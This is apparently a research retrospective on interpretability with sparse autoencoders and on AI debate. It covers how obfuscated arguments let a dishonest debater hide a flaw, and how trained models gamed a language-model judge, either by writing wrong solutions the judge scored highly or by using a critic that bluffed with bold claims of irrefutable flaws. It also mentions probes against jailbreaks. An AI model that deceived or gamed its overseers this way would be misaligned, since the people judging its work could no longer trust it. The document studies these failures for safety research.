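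An encoder that can take several steps avoids this problem. It subtracts its first reconstruction from the input, which leaves half of each feature. It then adds half of this remainder to the code, giving (0.75, 0.75, 0), and continues towards (1, 1, 0). When only one feature is present, nothing remains after the first step, so the encoder stops.

Older sparse coding methods compute a code through repeated steps, which is slow. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained networks to approximate the result quickly. A network that imitated a few of the repeated steps came much closer to the best code than a simple one-step encoder did. O'Neill and colleagues extended this finding to SAEs in 2024, proving that an SAE's encoder can't in general reach the best code. They called the shortfall an amortisation gap.

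Bricken and colleagues made this choice knowingly in 2023. They first tried several of the classic methods, and preferred the SAE partly because it could handle billions of data points. They also thought a repeated search might be "too strong". A language model's own layers also process their input in one step, so the model may be unable to use a feature that only a long search can recover. This argument is reasonable, though a deep model has many layers in which to separate features that one layer leaves mixed together. O'Neill's proof doesn't settle the question, because it concerns the best code for the data and not the features that the model uses.

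### Features that split and absorb each other

When Bricken and colleagues gave their SAE more units, its features split. With 512 units, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 units, three did, one mainly to letters, one to digits and one to strings that encode ordinary text. A larger SAE had over a hundred units for the word "the" in different contexts. The team called this feature splitting and did not see it as a serious problem, because a small SAE might serve as a summary of a large one.

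A year later, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a more damaging version. Suppose a model represents "this word starts with S" and "this word is *short*" by two perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. An SAE with one unit for each feature needs both units active on the word "short", which gives an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the unit for "short" instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activations perfectly by itself at strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. Nothing changes for other words that start with S, so leaving the "starts with S" unit off whenever the word is "short" lowers the SAE's total penalty.

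Absorption improves sparsity because one feature implies the other. If "short" could occur without an initial S, the tilted direction would sometimes reconstruct an S that wasn't there, and that error could cancel the gain. The same argument applies without an L1 penalty, since a top-k SAE has a fixed number of active units and absorption frees one of them.

Chanin and colleagues found this in real SAEs, including hundreds that Google DeepMind had released for its model Gemma 2 2B. In one of these SAEs, a unit looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but it stayed off for "short". Instead, a unit for the word "short" came on, and its direction pointed slightly towards "starts with S". When they removed that small component, switching off the "short" unit no longer had much effect on whether the model could name the first letter. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested,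 and more often in wider and sparser ones. Their measure counts only clear cases, so it probably understates the problem.

A person who reads the examples that activate a unit most strongly will find that they all fit the label. The list never includes the exceptions, which are cases that fit the label but don't activate the unit. This is a risk for safety work, because a unit labelled "deception" might miss some kinds of deception in the same way.

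Work on structured sparsity had already dealt with related features. In 2011, Rodolphe Jenatton and colleagues published a method of hierarchical sparse coding whose penalty lets a specific element be active only if the more general one above it is active too. Chanin's team names that paper, and a 2009 paper on overlapping groups, as possible sources of a fix for absorption. Neither paper was a warning about absorption, but Jenatton's team had evidently noticed that the ordinary sparsity penalty ignores hierarchies, since they designed a special one to account for them.

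The evidence was also available before 2024. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their unit for Arabic script failed to fire on the prefix "al-", and that another unit fired in exactly those places. Cunningham and colleagues had a unit for apostrophes that missed some of them, which other units covered. Bricken's team also suggested two explanations for their many units for "the". One was that the L1 penalty might push too far towards sparsity. The other, which they thought was likely to be true to some extent, was that the model really does have separate features for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics.

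### Dead units and unstable dictionaries

Some units stop responding to any input during training. Bricken and colleagues counted 168 such dead units among the 4,096 in the SAE they studied most. During training, they reset silent units to match data that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein had recommended nearly the same step in 2006 for K-SVD, a widely used method of dictionary learning. They suggested replacing a rarely used direction with a badly represented data point.

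Knowing the remedy didn't let anyone predict how common dead units would become in large SAEs. In the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 2% of 1 million units were dead, 35% of 4 million and 65% of 34 million. The largest SAE was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live units. The following month, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a 16-million-unit SAE with only 7% dead units, so the high proportions turned out to be mostly due to training technique.

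Instability between runs is harder to dismiss. If SAEs discover a model's real features, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved in 2006 that a dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scaling of its directions, if, among other conditions, each data point is an exact sum of sufficiently few directions and the data include enough different combinations. SAEs on language models don't meet these conditions. Templeton's reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, which is far from exact, and nobody knows the right number of units. So the theory gave no reason to expect two SAEs to agree, but it didn't show how much they would differ.

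Early results on whether SAEs find the same features each time were encouraging. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that differed only in their random starting points, then trained an SAE on each. For the typical unit in one SAE, the best match in the other had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose ran a test that was easier in one respect, because they kept the model and data the same and changed only the SAE's starting point. In an SAE with 131,000 units for Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the features were shared between runs. The two figures measure different things and come from very different models. Still, if most of an SAE's features depend on its random starting point, it is hard to defend the claim that they are a complete list of the model's features.

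### Controls and practical tests

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones and found that some methods produced almost the same maps as before, so those maps could not have explained what the network had learned. The test takes little compute and applies to almost any interpretability method.

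Bricken and colleagues ran a version of this test by shuffling the weights of their transformer and training an SAE on the result. They found many units that responded to a single token, along with others that made no sense to them, and concluded that the features from the trained network were richer. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues repeated the exercise on larger models with automatic scoring, and SAEs for randomised networks scored about as well as SAEs for trained ones. The two findings are compatible, because a unit that fires only on the word "file" is trivial to describe and so scores highly. Many researchers were using these scores as evidence that SAEs had found something the model had learned, and Heap's result undermines that evidence.

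*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data and also compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had some components fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored nearly as well as the fully trained ones on common measures.

The most consequential comparisons were with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations using labelled examples, for instance of honest and dishonest statements. If an SAE breaks activations into meaningful parts, a classifier built from those parts should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, under conditions where they expected SAEs to have an advantage: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test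 data that differed from the training data. On average across the tasks, probes built on SAE units did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. The SAE probes did better on some individual tasks, so the researchers also added them to a set of other methods and picked the best method for each task. This gave no consistent improvement over the same set without SAEs.

Kantamneni and Joshua Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted SAEs to win. Several times a promising result misled them, and the advantage disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

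*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) tested steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. The researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE units, which should have favoured SAEs, and had each method try to work a concept into a Gemma 2 model's answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency, and a zero on any of the three made the overall score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while SAEs scored below 0.2.

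Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, a task with a direct use in safety. The difficult part of the test used kinds of jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on these. A probe that used a single SAE unit could not fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 units could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed roughly half of that gap. In March 2025, seven months after releasing its large collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, the team announced that it was giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being because of this and parallel work.

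These three results are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind tests and the Kantamneni paper. But Rajamanoharan had led the work on gated and JumpReLU SAEs, so he had good reason to want the method to succeed. The AxBench team was separate and used a different task.

### What defenders of the method reply

Linear probes need labelled examples of something a researcher has already thought of, while an SAE can find things nobody was looking for, as Templeton and colleagues had argued in 2024. When they asked Claude to "forget" a word, which it can't do, it replied that it had. Among the active features they found one for internal conflict, and when they amplified it, Claude replied that it still knew the word. They doubted that they would have thought of that feature in advance. They also built simple probes from the same few examples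 they had used to find their features. They couldn't interpret any of these probes, and most of them failed to steer the model.

This reply is partly right. The 2025 tests mostly gave every method a concept to find, which is when probes are strongest. But the claim that SAEs are good for discovery should be tested separately against other means of discovery, such as searching through a model's outputs. Templeton and colleagues themselves said it remained to be seen whether the advantage of SAEs was compelling in practice.

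A second reply is that the tests used SAEs badly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to AxBench and found that SAEs could come close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, if researchers chose and labelled the units more carefully. Their selection procedure uses supervision, though, which gives up part of what made SAEs attractive. Their finding also suggests that some of the poor result in 2025 came from bad labels rather than bad directions.

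Others changed the design. Matryoshka SAEs, from 2025, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each small one to reconstruct the activations by itself, which it does less well if a specific unit absorbs a general feature. Anthropic's team moved to a relative of the SAE called a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the same activations. In 2025 they used transcoders for circuit tracing, which follows how one feature leads to another as a model answers a particular prompt. They said this gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

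Many people still use SAEs in 2026. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) treats them as a scalable way to explore what a model represents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026), a critical survey, cites work that uses them to filter training data, retrieve documents, steer refusals and remove knowledge from models. These aims are narrower than checking a model's complete list of features to rule out deception.

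### Which faults theory could have predicted

The table gives the closest forerunner of each fault and the year in which someone reported the fault in SAEs.

| Fault | Earlier work | Reported in SAEs | Lag | Predictable from theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken activations | Fan and Li, 2001 | Wright and Sharkey, 2024 | 23 years | Yes, including the size |
| One-pass encoder misses the best code | Gregor and LeCun, 2010 | O'Neill and colleagues, 2024 | 14 years | Yes, but not how much it matters |
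| Absorption | Jenatton and colleagues, 2011 | Chanin and colleagues, 2024 | 13 years | Yes, but not how often it occurs |
| Dead units | Aharon and colleagues, 2006 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | 17 years | Yes, but not the rate in large SAEs |
| Different features in each run | Aharon and colleagues, 2006 | Paulo and Belrose, 2025 | 19 years | Only that agreement wasn't guaranteed |
| High scores on random networks | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Heap and colleagues, 2025 | 7 years | The need for the test, not its result |
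| Worse than linear probes | None that predicted it | Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 | – | No |

The lags are a poor measure of how long anyone overlooked a problem, because hardly anybody was training SAEs on language models before 2022. A fairer starting point is the autumn of 2023, when the first two papers appeared. Researchers reported shrinkage within about six months of that, absorption within a year, and the comparison with probes within a year and a half.

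Shrinkage is the clearest case of a fault that a reviewer could have found without running an experiment. Anyone who had taken a course on the lasso could have spotted the problem in the loss function and estimated its size. Absorption was a little harder to foresee. The calculation takes a few lines, but a reviewer would first have had to ask what happens when one feature implies another, and the theory of superposition at the time mostly dealt with features that occur independently. Bricken and colleagues didn't need a reviewer to point out the compromise in the one-pass encoder, since they already knew about it and gave their reasons.

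A review of the older literature in 2022 would have produced false alarms too. Recovering the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large problem. A cautious reviewer might well have ranked this as the top risk, yet researchers still trained SAEs with millions of interpretable units. Bricken and colleagues considered the cost of scaling a main risk. They estimated that an SAE with 100 times as many units as a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the model itself. The estimate was reasonable, and Templeton and colleagues later said much the same about the cost of finding every feature, but DeepMind changed its priorities for other reasons.

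Researchers could repair most of the faults that theory could have predicted. The result that changed a plan was SAEs' poor performance compared with linear probes, which no theorem implied. Absorption made this result more likely, because a unit with arbitrary gaps in what it detects is a poor classifier. In September 2024, Chanin and colleagues had already found that no SAE unit matched a linear probe at recognising first letters, but that was a small, artificial task. The larger tests came five months later. Researchers could have run them sooner, since linear probes had been standard for years and by early 2024 anyone could download SAEs for GPT-2, a small, well-studied language model. A premortem on how SAEs might turn out to be accurate and interpretable but still not useful would have suggested comparing them with linear probes, though it could not have established the result.

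## How obfuscated arguments came to light in AI debate research

Unlike the work on sparse autoencoders, debate research began with a theorem. Its main obstacle came from an assumption that the people who proved the theorem had written down.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge alone. Two copies of a system each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training adjusts both copies to win more often. After training, a user can take the system's answer without a debate.

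Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only this last point, without hearing about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers.

A full justification would cover an enormous tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies. A debate follows a single path through this tree. If both debaters are strong, each directs the debate to the other's weakest point, so one path is evidence about the whole tree. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues considered an empirical question for each setting.

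### What the theorem promises

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Time or memory is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Five classes matter here, and each contains the ones above it.

| Class | Yes-or-no problems for which… |
|---|---|
| P | a program can find the answer in polynomial time |
| NP | every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time |
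| MA | the same holds, but the checker may use random numbers and has a small chance of error |
| PSPACE | a program can find the answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes |
| NEXP | every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time |

Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time. Alone, this judge can solve only problems in P. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can check a proof from her, which covers NP. If Bob may reply, Alice wins only if there is a statement she can make that the judge accepts for every reply Bob could give. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. It is a textbook result that such conditions can express every problem in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question. So for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge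 with which optimal play gives the right answer.

One example from the debate research is counting the prime numbers below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime, although the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers.

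At every split, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. The theorem ensures this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as only analogies, and didn't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The results gave them hope that the judge's limits need not limit the AI system.

### The worries in the 2018 paper

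Irving and colleagues discussed ten reasons to worry about debate, beginning with judges who believe what they want to hear. Some of what they wrote comes close to describing the problem of obfuscated arguments, which researchers identified later.

In section 5.5 they noted that no practical system can play optimally, so the behavior of nearly optimal debaters matters. They hoped that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but would not try to mislead, and admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument". They identified the right condition, since obfuscated arguments work only on debaters who fall short of optimal play. But they described an honest debater who occasionally overlooks something, whereas in the later problem an opponent chooses the argument so that the flaw can't be found. They suggested adding randomness to the theory, but this would probably have missed the problem,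 because random mistakes aren't concentrated where an opponent wants them.

Section 5.9 comes closer to describing obfuscated arguments. The halving method can check a long simulation only if each step fully determines the next. If some steps are random, Alice can choose their outcomes herself. If she claims that a hundred coin tosses all came up heads, Bob can't object to any single toss, even though the whole sequence is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues saw that a dishonest debater could make each step plausible and the result extremely unlikely, and they left the problem open. An obfuscated argument also looks plausible at each step, but it contains a false step that nobody can locate, whereas no single step in the simulation is false.

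In the first item of future work in Section 8, Irving and colleagues noted that their theory models agents with "unlimited computational power", the assumption that later failed. They asked for more refined models but didn't say what might go wrong without them.

In favour of one variant of the game, they remarked in passing that if each debater could see the other's internal activations, intentional lies would become "trivial to discover if not to refute". An honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument is in this position, knowing that the other side is lying but unable to show where.

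Elsewhere they assumed that a debater can find the flaw. In section 5.2, Alice attacks a proof thousands of pages long by naming the lemma with the first mistake. They worried about whether a judge who doesn't understand the words in the lemma could settle the dispute, but did not ask how Alice had found the right lemma.

By 2018, the ideas needed to foresee the problem had been published. "AI safety via debate" named the assumption that later failed but didn't rank it as a main risk. None of the ten headings concerns a debater's ability to find flaws, and several concern the human judge. The order of the headings is only a rough guide to what the authors thought most important.

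### Experiments with people as debaters

The 2018 proposal had been tested only in a small trial with images of handwritten digits. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano then led work at OpenAI in which people played the debaters. They described their findings in *Debate update* in December 2020.

The debates were about physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when icebergs with various things inside them melt. The debaters knew more physics than the judges, as a future AI system would know more than its overseers. The team recruited its first judges online, but they were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team therefore admitted only people who answered all five questions correctly on a test of attention and critical reasoning. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, because debates judged by people who could solve the problems without help would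 not have been a fair test.

In April 2021, Barnes said on Daniel Filan's podcast that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. People played the game to win, and when a dishonest debater found a way to win, the team changed the rules.

| Weakness they found | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| A debater gave vague answers and steered away from weak points | Each side states separate claims, and the debate continues on one of them |
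| True claims together suggested something false | Either side can turn the debate to whether the claims support the answer |
| A debater used a phrase in two senses | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from when it made the statement |
| A debater kept the debate going round in circles | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a little of the score |
| Claiming 99.99% certainty won more often than honestly claiming 98% | Points depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

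The team introduced cross-examination, the questioning of a debater's earlier copy, because of a debate about an iceberg. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to include a trapped air bubble in one part of the argument and to exclude it in another. A judge who saw only one part couldn't notice the switch. An earlier copy of an AI debater has no information about which part the question concerns, so it has to commit to one meaning. In debates between people, the team questioned a debater's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

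Barnes had first tried to make debaters write down all their claims in advance, which was hopeless because there were too many. According to her, the solution, cross-examination, came when Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had once done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. In theory, cross-examination also lets debate between computationally unlimited debaters solve problems in NEXP, rather than only those in PSPACE.

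This was effectively a builder-breaker exercise. The team found a fix for nearly every flaw it uncovered, but found none for obfuscated arguments.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano gave an example from formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a claim *F* that both debaters know to be false. She picks a statement *A* that, as far as either of them can tell, has an even chance of being true. She then makes two claims:

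1. *A*
2. If *A*, then *F*

Together they imply *F*. In logic, "if *A*, then *F*" is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of her claims is false: claim 1 if *A* is false, and claim 2 if *A* is true. Bob knows that one of them is wrong, but neither he nor she can tell which.

She can defend each claim in much the same way. To support a claim *X*, she picks a new statement *B* with an even chance of being true and asserts "if *B*, then *X*" and "if (if *B*, then *X*), then *X*". When *X* is true, both of these are true. When *X* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on *B*. With *B* for the first claim and *C* for the second, the argument now has four parts:

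| If… | …the only false part is |
|---|---|
| *A* is false and *B* is true | if *B*, then *A* |
| *A* is false and *B* is false | if (if *B*, then *A*), then *A* |
| *A* is true and *C* is true | if *C*, then (if *A*, then *F*) |
| *A* is true and *C* is false | if (if *C*, then (if *A*, then *F*)), then (if *A*, then *F*) |

Each case has a probability of one quarter. After *d* rounds of splitting, there are 2^*d* claims. Exactly one is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. For *d* = 10, there are 1,024 claims, so checking one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one. Debate does no better, because Bob has to guess the right half ten times in a row, which has the same probability. Alice only has to invent the ten statements on the path the debate follows.

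The example is simplified, since anyone who could tell whether *A* is true would know which half to attack. It works only with statements that both debaters find hard to judge true or false.

A second example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody outside its makers has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater can prove with a quick test that the number isn't prime, so one of the two claims must be false, but can't say which, because knowing that would help to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work in practice, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime.

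The physics arguments worried the team more. The dishonest debater picked a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's wrong answer were correct, and was about 50% likely otherwise. The subclaim also had to sound like something an honest debater would say. After enough of these steps, the debater had collected false but relevant assumptions from which almost anything followed. As far as the team could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics problem they had studied.

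A rule against long arguments with many necessary steps would also block honest ones. The team wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and with less than half of each tree expanded, there were already about 30 claims. To side with the honest debater on individual claims, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which is difficult for someone who knows little physics. A dishonest debater can also respond to a long true argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees one debater who trusts a complicated argument and another who claims it contains an error but can't locate it.

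### From PSPACE to MA

The original theorem covered PSPACE because its debaters could always find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. MA (Merlin-Arthur) is the class of problems for which a prover, Merlin, can supply a complete proof of polynomial length that a verifier, Arthur, checks using random numbers.

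Nearly all complexity theorists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved that it is smaller at all. MA is NP with a slightly more powerful checker, so in theory two debaters with limited computing power can achieve little more than one who writes out the whole argument.

Classes like these describe how the computing resources needed grow as problems get larger, but Barnes and Christiano thought the practical consequence was serious too. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer, but they can far less often write down an argument for it in which a layperson can check every step. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases, and a trained AI system is likely to have a lot of knowledge of this kind. Debate might still help people check arguments that are too long for them to follow alone, but these arguments would have to be short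 compared with the computation used in training, or still hold up if they contained several mistakes.

### Who had seen the problem before

Barnes and Christiano claimed little originality. "Geoffrey and others raised this general problem several years ago," they wrote, referring to Irving and to cases in which optimal play is computationally intractable. Their new claim was that a dishonest debater in an ordinary-language debate can often create such a case and make it hard to tell apart from honest play.

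Barnes and Christiano linked a document as evidence of the earlier warning, but a reader commented under the post that it appeared to be private. Because the warning has no public text or date, it counts only as a recollection under the rules for dated evidence. The recollection is credible because they were giving away credit they could have kept. Barnes also told Filan that the intractability of optimal play was already in the 2018 paper. The paper does mention unlimited computing power and the limits of practical play, but it doesn't describe a dishonest debater who exploits those limits.

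The new finding was tentative. Barnes said that the team had made a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and judged that a practised debater could generally construct them, but they hadn't established this by experiment. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Later theorists nevertheless treated the problem as a major obstacle, and the two-line argument about RSA-2048 shows that it exists in principle.

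Older work in complexity theory contained hints of the problem, though most of it would have led a reviewer away from it. The mathematics behind the 2018 theorem goes back to Chandra and colleagues in 1981, and Feige and Kilian extended it in 1997, but both papers assumed competing provers with unlimited computing power. Researchers who wanted to check an untrusted server's work had to consider how much computation the prover needed. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed proofs for this purpose in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time, and by 2013 Canetti and colleagues had studied competing provers in the same setting. This literature would have given a reviewer a reason to ask how much computation an honest debater needs. It didn't contain the obfuscated argument, because a server that has carried out a computation itself can look up what happened at each step.

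Alex Zhu raised a different problem in a 2019 forum post about HCH and Ramanujan. HCH is an idealised procedure in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can ask further copies. It underlies amplification, a close relative of debate that Eliezer Yudkowsky had also criticised. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan found many correct formulas by intuition, without writing down proofs. Someone like him would do badly as an honest debater because he would have no chain of small steps to show the judge. Barnes and Christiano later described experts having the same difficulty justifying true claims, but the Ramanujan example doesn't cover lies that are hard to refute.

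A reviewer in 2018 could have found the problem without running experiments, by taking the item about unlimited computing power and asking for a case in which an honest debater with limited computing power loses. RSA numbers were a standard example of a problem that is easy to state but too hard to solve. The reviewer could not have learned this way whether the trick also works on ordinary questions about icebergs, which determines how much it matters. Nobody appears to have estimated in advance how long a solution would take. After getting the result, Barnes and Christiano changed their plans and turned to other ways of checking what a model has learned from data.

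### Protocols designed to avoid the problem

One reader of the 2020 post suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument at the start, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out. Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2023, is broadly similar. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, explains the protocol using the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning.

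1. One AI system carries out the whole review and records every step, including its prediction of what a human expert would decide at each point, such as whether a study has clear flaws.
2. The other system names one step that it thinks is wrong.
3. A person checks that step, and the result decides the debate.

However long the review is, people have to make only a fixed number of judgements. An honest system also needs little more computation than the task itself requires, even against a much more powerful opponent. The drawback is that the written record has to consist of steps that people can judge. An AI system may use far fewer steps, which people can't understand, and translating them could make the record impossibly long.

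The obvious remedy, recording only the AI system's own steps and expanding whichever one is disputed, brings obfuscated arguments back because the record can now contain answers that neither system can check. If exactly one of those answers is false, the honest system can't tell which one.

The post proposes a countermeasure. If Alice claims to know that a huge number has no factors in certain ranges, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. Since he knows the factors, he can expose her if she pretends to know the answer. This fails for some puzzles based on cryptographic functions, where nobody can produce a puzzle with a known solution. A commenter also asked why the fresh copy couldn't just say that it didn't know. The reply conceded that this answer would count against Alice only if the two problems were equally hard, and that there was no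 satisfactory way yet to define that kind of similarity.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a different debate protocol. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, no longer has to find the false one and only gives each a probability. Alice then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

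In the example with 1,024 claims, Bob can give each claim a probability of 1,023 in 1,024. As far as anyone can tell, that is exactly right, so Alice has nothing to attack and gains nothing by lying. But suppose Alice is honest and all 1,024 of her steps are true and necessary. A dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities and say that her conclusion is false. Each probability is wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for Alice to win on.

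The protocol therefore works for an honest prover only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one where small changes to the subclaims' probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. She must also be able to answer the subclaims herself. An argument that draws on many separate pieces of evidence can be stable, as when a programmer runs many different tests to show that code works. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can win on average with computation comparable to hers, whether or not her argument is stable.

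As Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the protocol can't separate true from false arguments when both are unstable, which is a serious limitation. Barnes and Christiano had been unable to tell these arguments apart in 2020. The protocol rejects them all, which is safe, but nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. The theory also treats human judgements as the standard of truth, so it gives no protection against errors that judges make consistently. The first preprint had a mistake in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the researchers found and fixed it, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

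*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the approach. Bob may object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim to pursue. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a topic support some assumption. If she claims that 66 do when most don't, at least 17 of the 66 must be false examples, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one at random. If she claims only 50, a single false example would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. In that case he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

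Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, not just on average. If the argument has *d* levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim is at least 1 in ρ^*d*, where ρ is a measure of sensitivity that equals 4 in the example with 66 papers. With three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, whereas the full tree would have 99³, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom.

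Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it uses people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them. For the logic example, where every claim depends on two others, ρ is 2. The figure for ten levels is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the same as for checking claims at random. So if a question has no sturdier argument than that, changing the rules of the debate will not help. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls for a theory centred on what AI systems can learn, whereas early work had assumed that they could solve even the hardest problems in PSPACE.

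### What happened when researchers trained debaters

Progress with real models came more slowly than the theory. Early attempts to train language models to debate didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report a gain. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate on code, logic and mathematics beat consultancy, in which only one side argues, as long as the judge was above a certain level of ability. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, made what they describe as the first attempt to train a prover and an estimator in full. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but still refer to "incentive misalignment" in their subtitle.

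The most informative result came from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026). The team trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, using a language model as the judge. When a single model wrote solutions and the judge scored them, the scores kept rising, but the proportion of correct solutions soon peaked and then fell because the model had learned to write incorrect solutions that the judge scored highly. When a second model criticised each solution before the judge decided, accuracy rose higher and then levelled off. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy under the judge alone and the best accuracy from training on the true answers.

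The critic also learned to fool the judge by writing in capitals and bold type and insisting that the solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that did not limit the length of the critic's visible criticism. Training runs that another group published in July 2026 had a similar problem. Their critic sometimes called a solution correct at first, then called it wrong in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even though the solutions continued to improve.

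"AI safety via debate" (2018) anticipated both difficulties. It listed ten worries, one of which was that training a system to be convincing sounds dangerous, and it suggested that debaters make their statements simultaneously in case speaking first or second gave an unfair advantage. Obfuscated arguments, which theorists have worked on since 2020, had little chance to appear in these experiments. A solution to a competition problem is short enough to write out in full, so the critic and the judge can read every step.

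## How published critiques of alignment plans compare with what happened

The 2018 debate paper criticised its own plan. Other alignment plans were criticised by outsiders, in dated posts that predicted what would go wrong. These posts amount to red-teaming, and enough time has passed to check some of the predictions against what happened. In some of the best-known posts, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) and Nate Soares (2022) criticise Paul Christiano's work, among other targets, and Stephen Casper (2023 and 2024) and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) criticise interpretability.

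A prediction can be scored only if events could have proved it wrong. "This plan will fail" barely meets that condition, because most research plans fail in some respect.

### Objections to Christiano's plans

Capability amplification was Christiano's proposal for making an AI system more capable without losing control of it. Researchers train a weak agent to behave well, for instance by having it imitate a person who thinks for one day. They then let many copies work together on questions too hard for one copy, train a new agent to imitate the group, and repeat. In March 2018 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote his objections, and the published version includes Christiano's replies.

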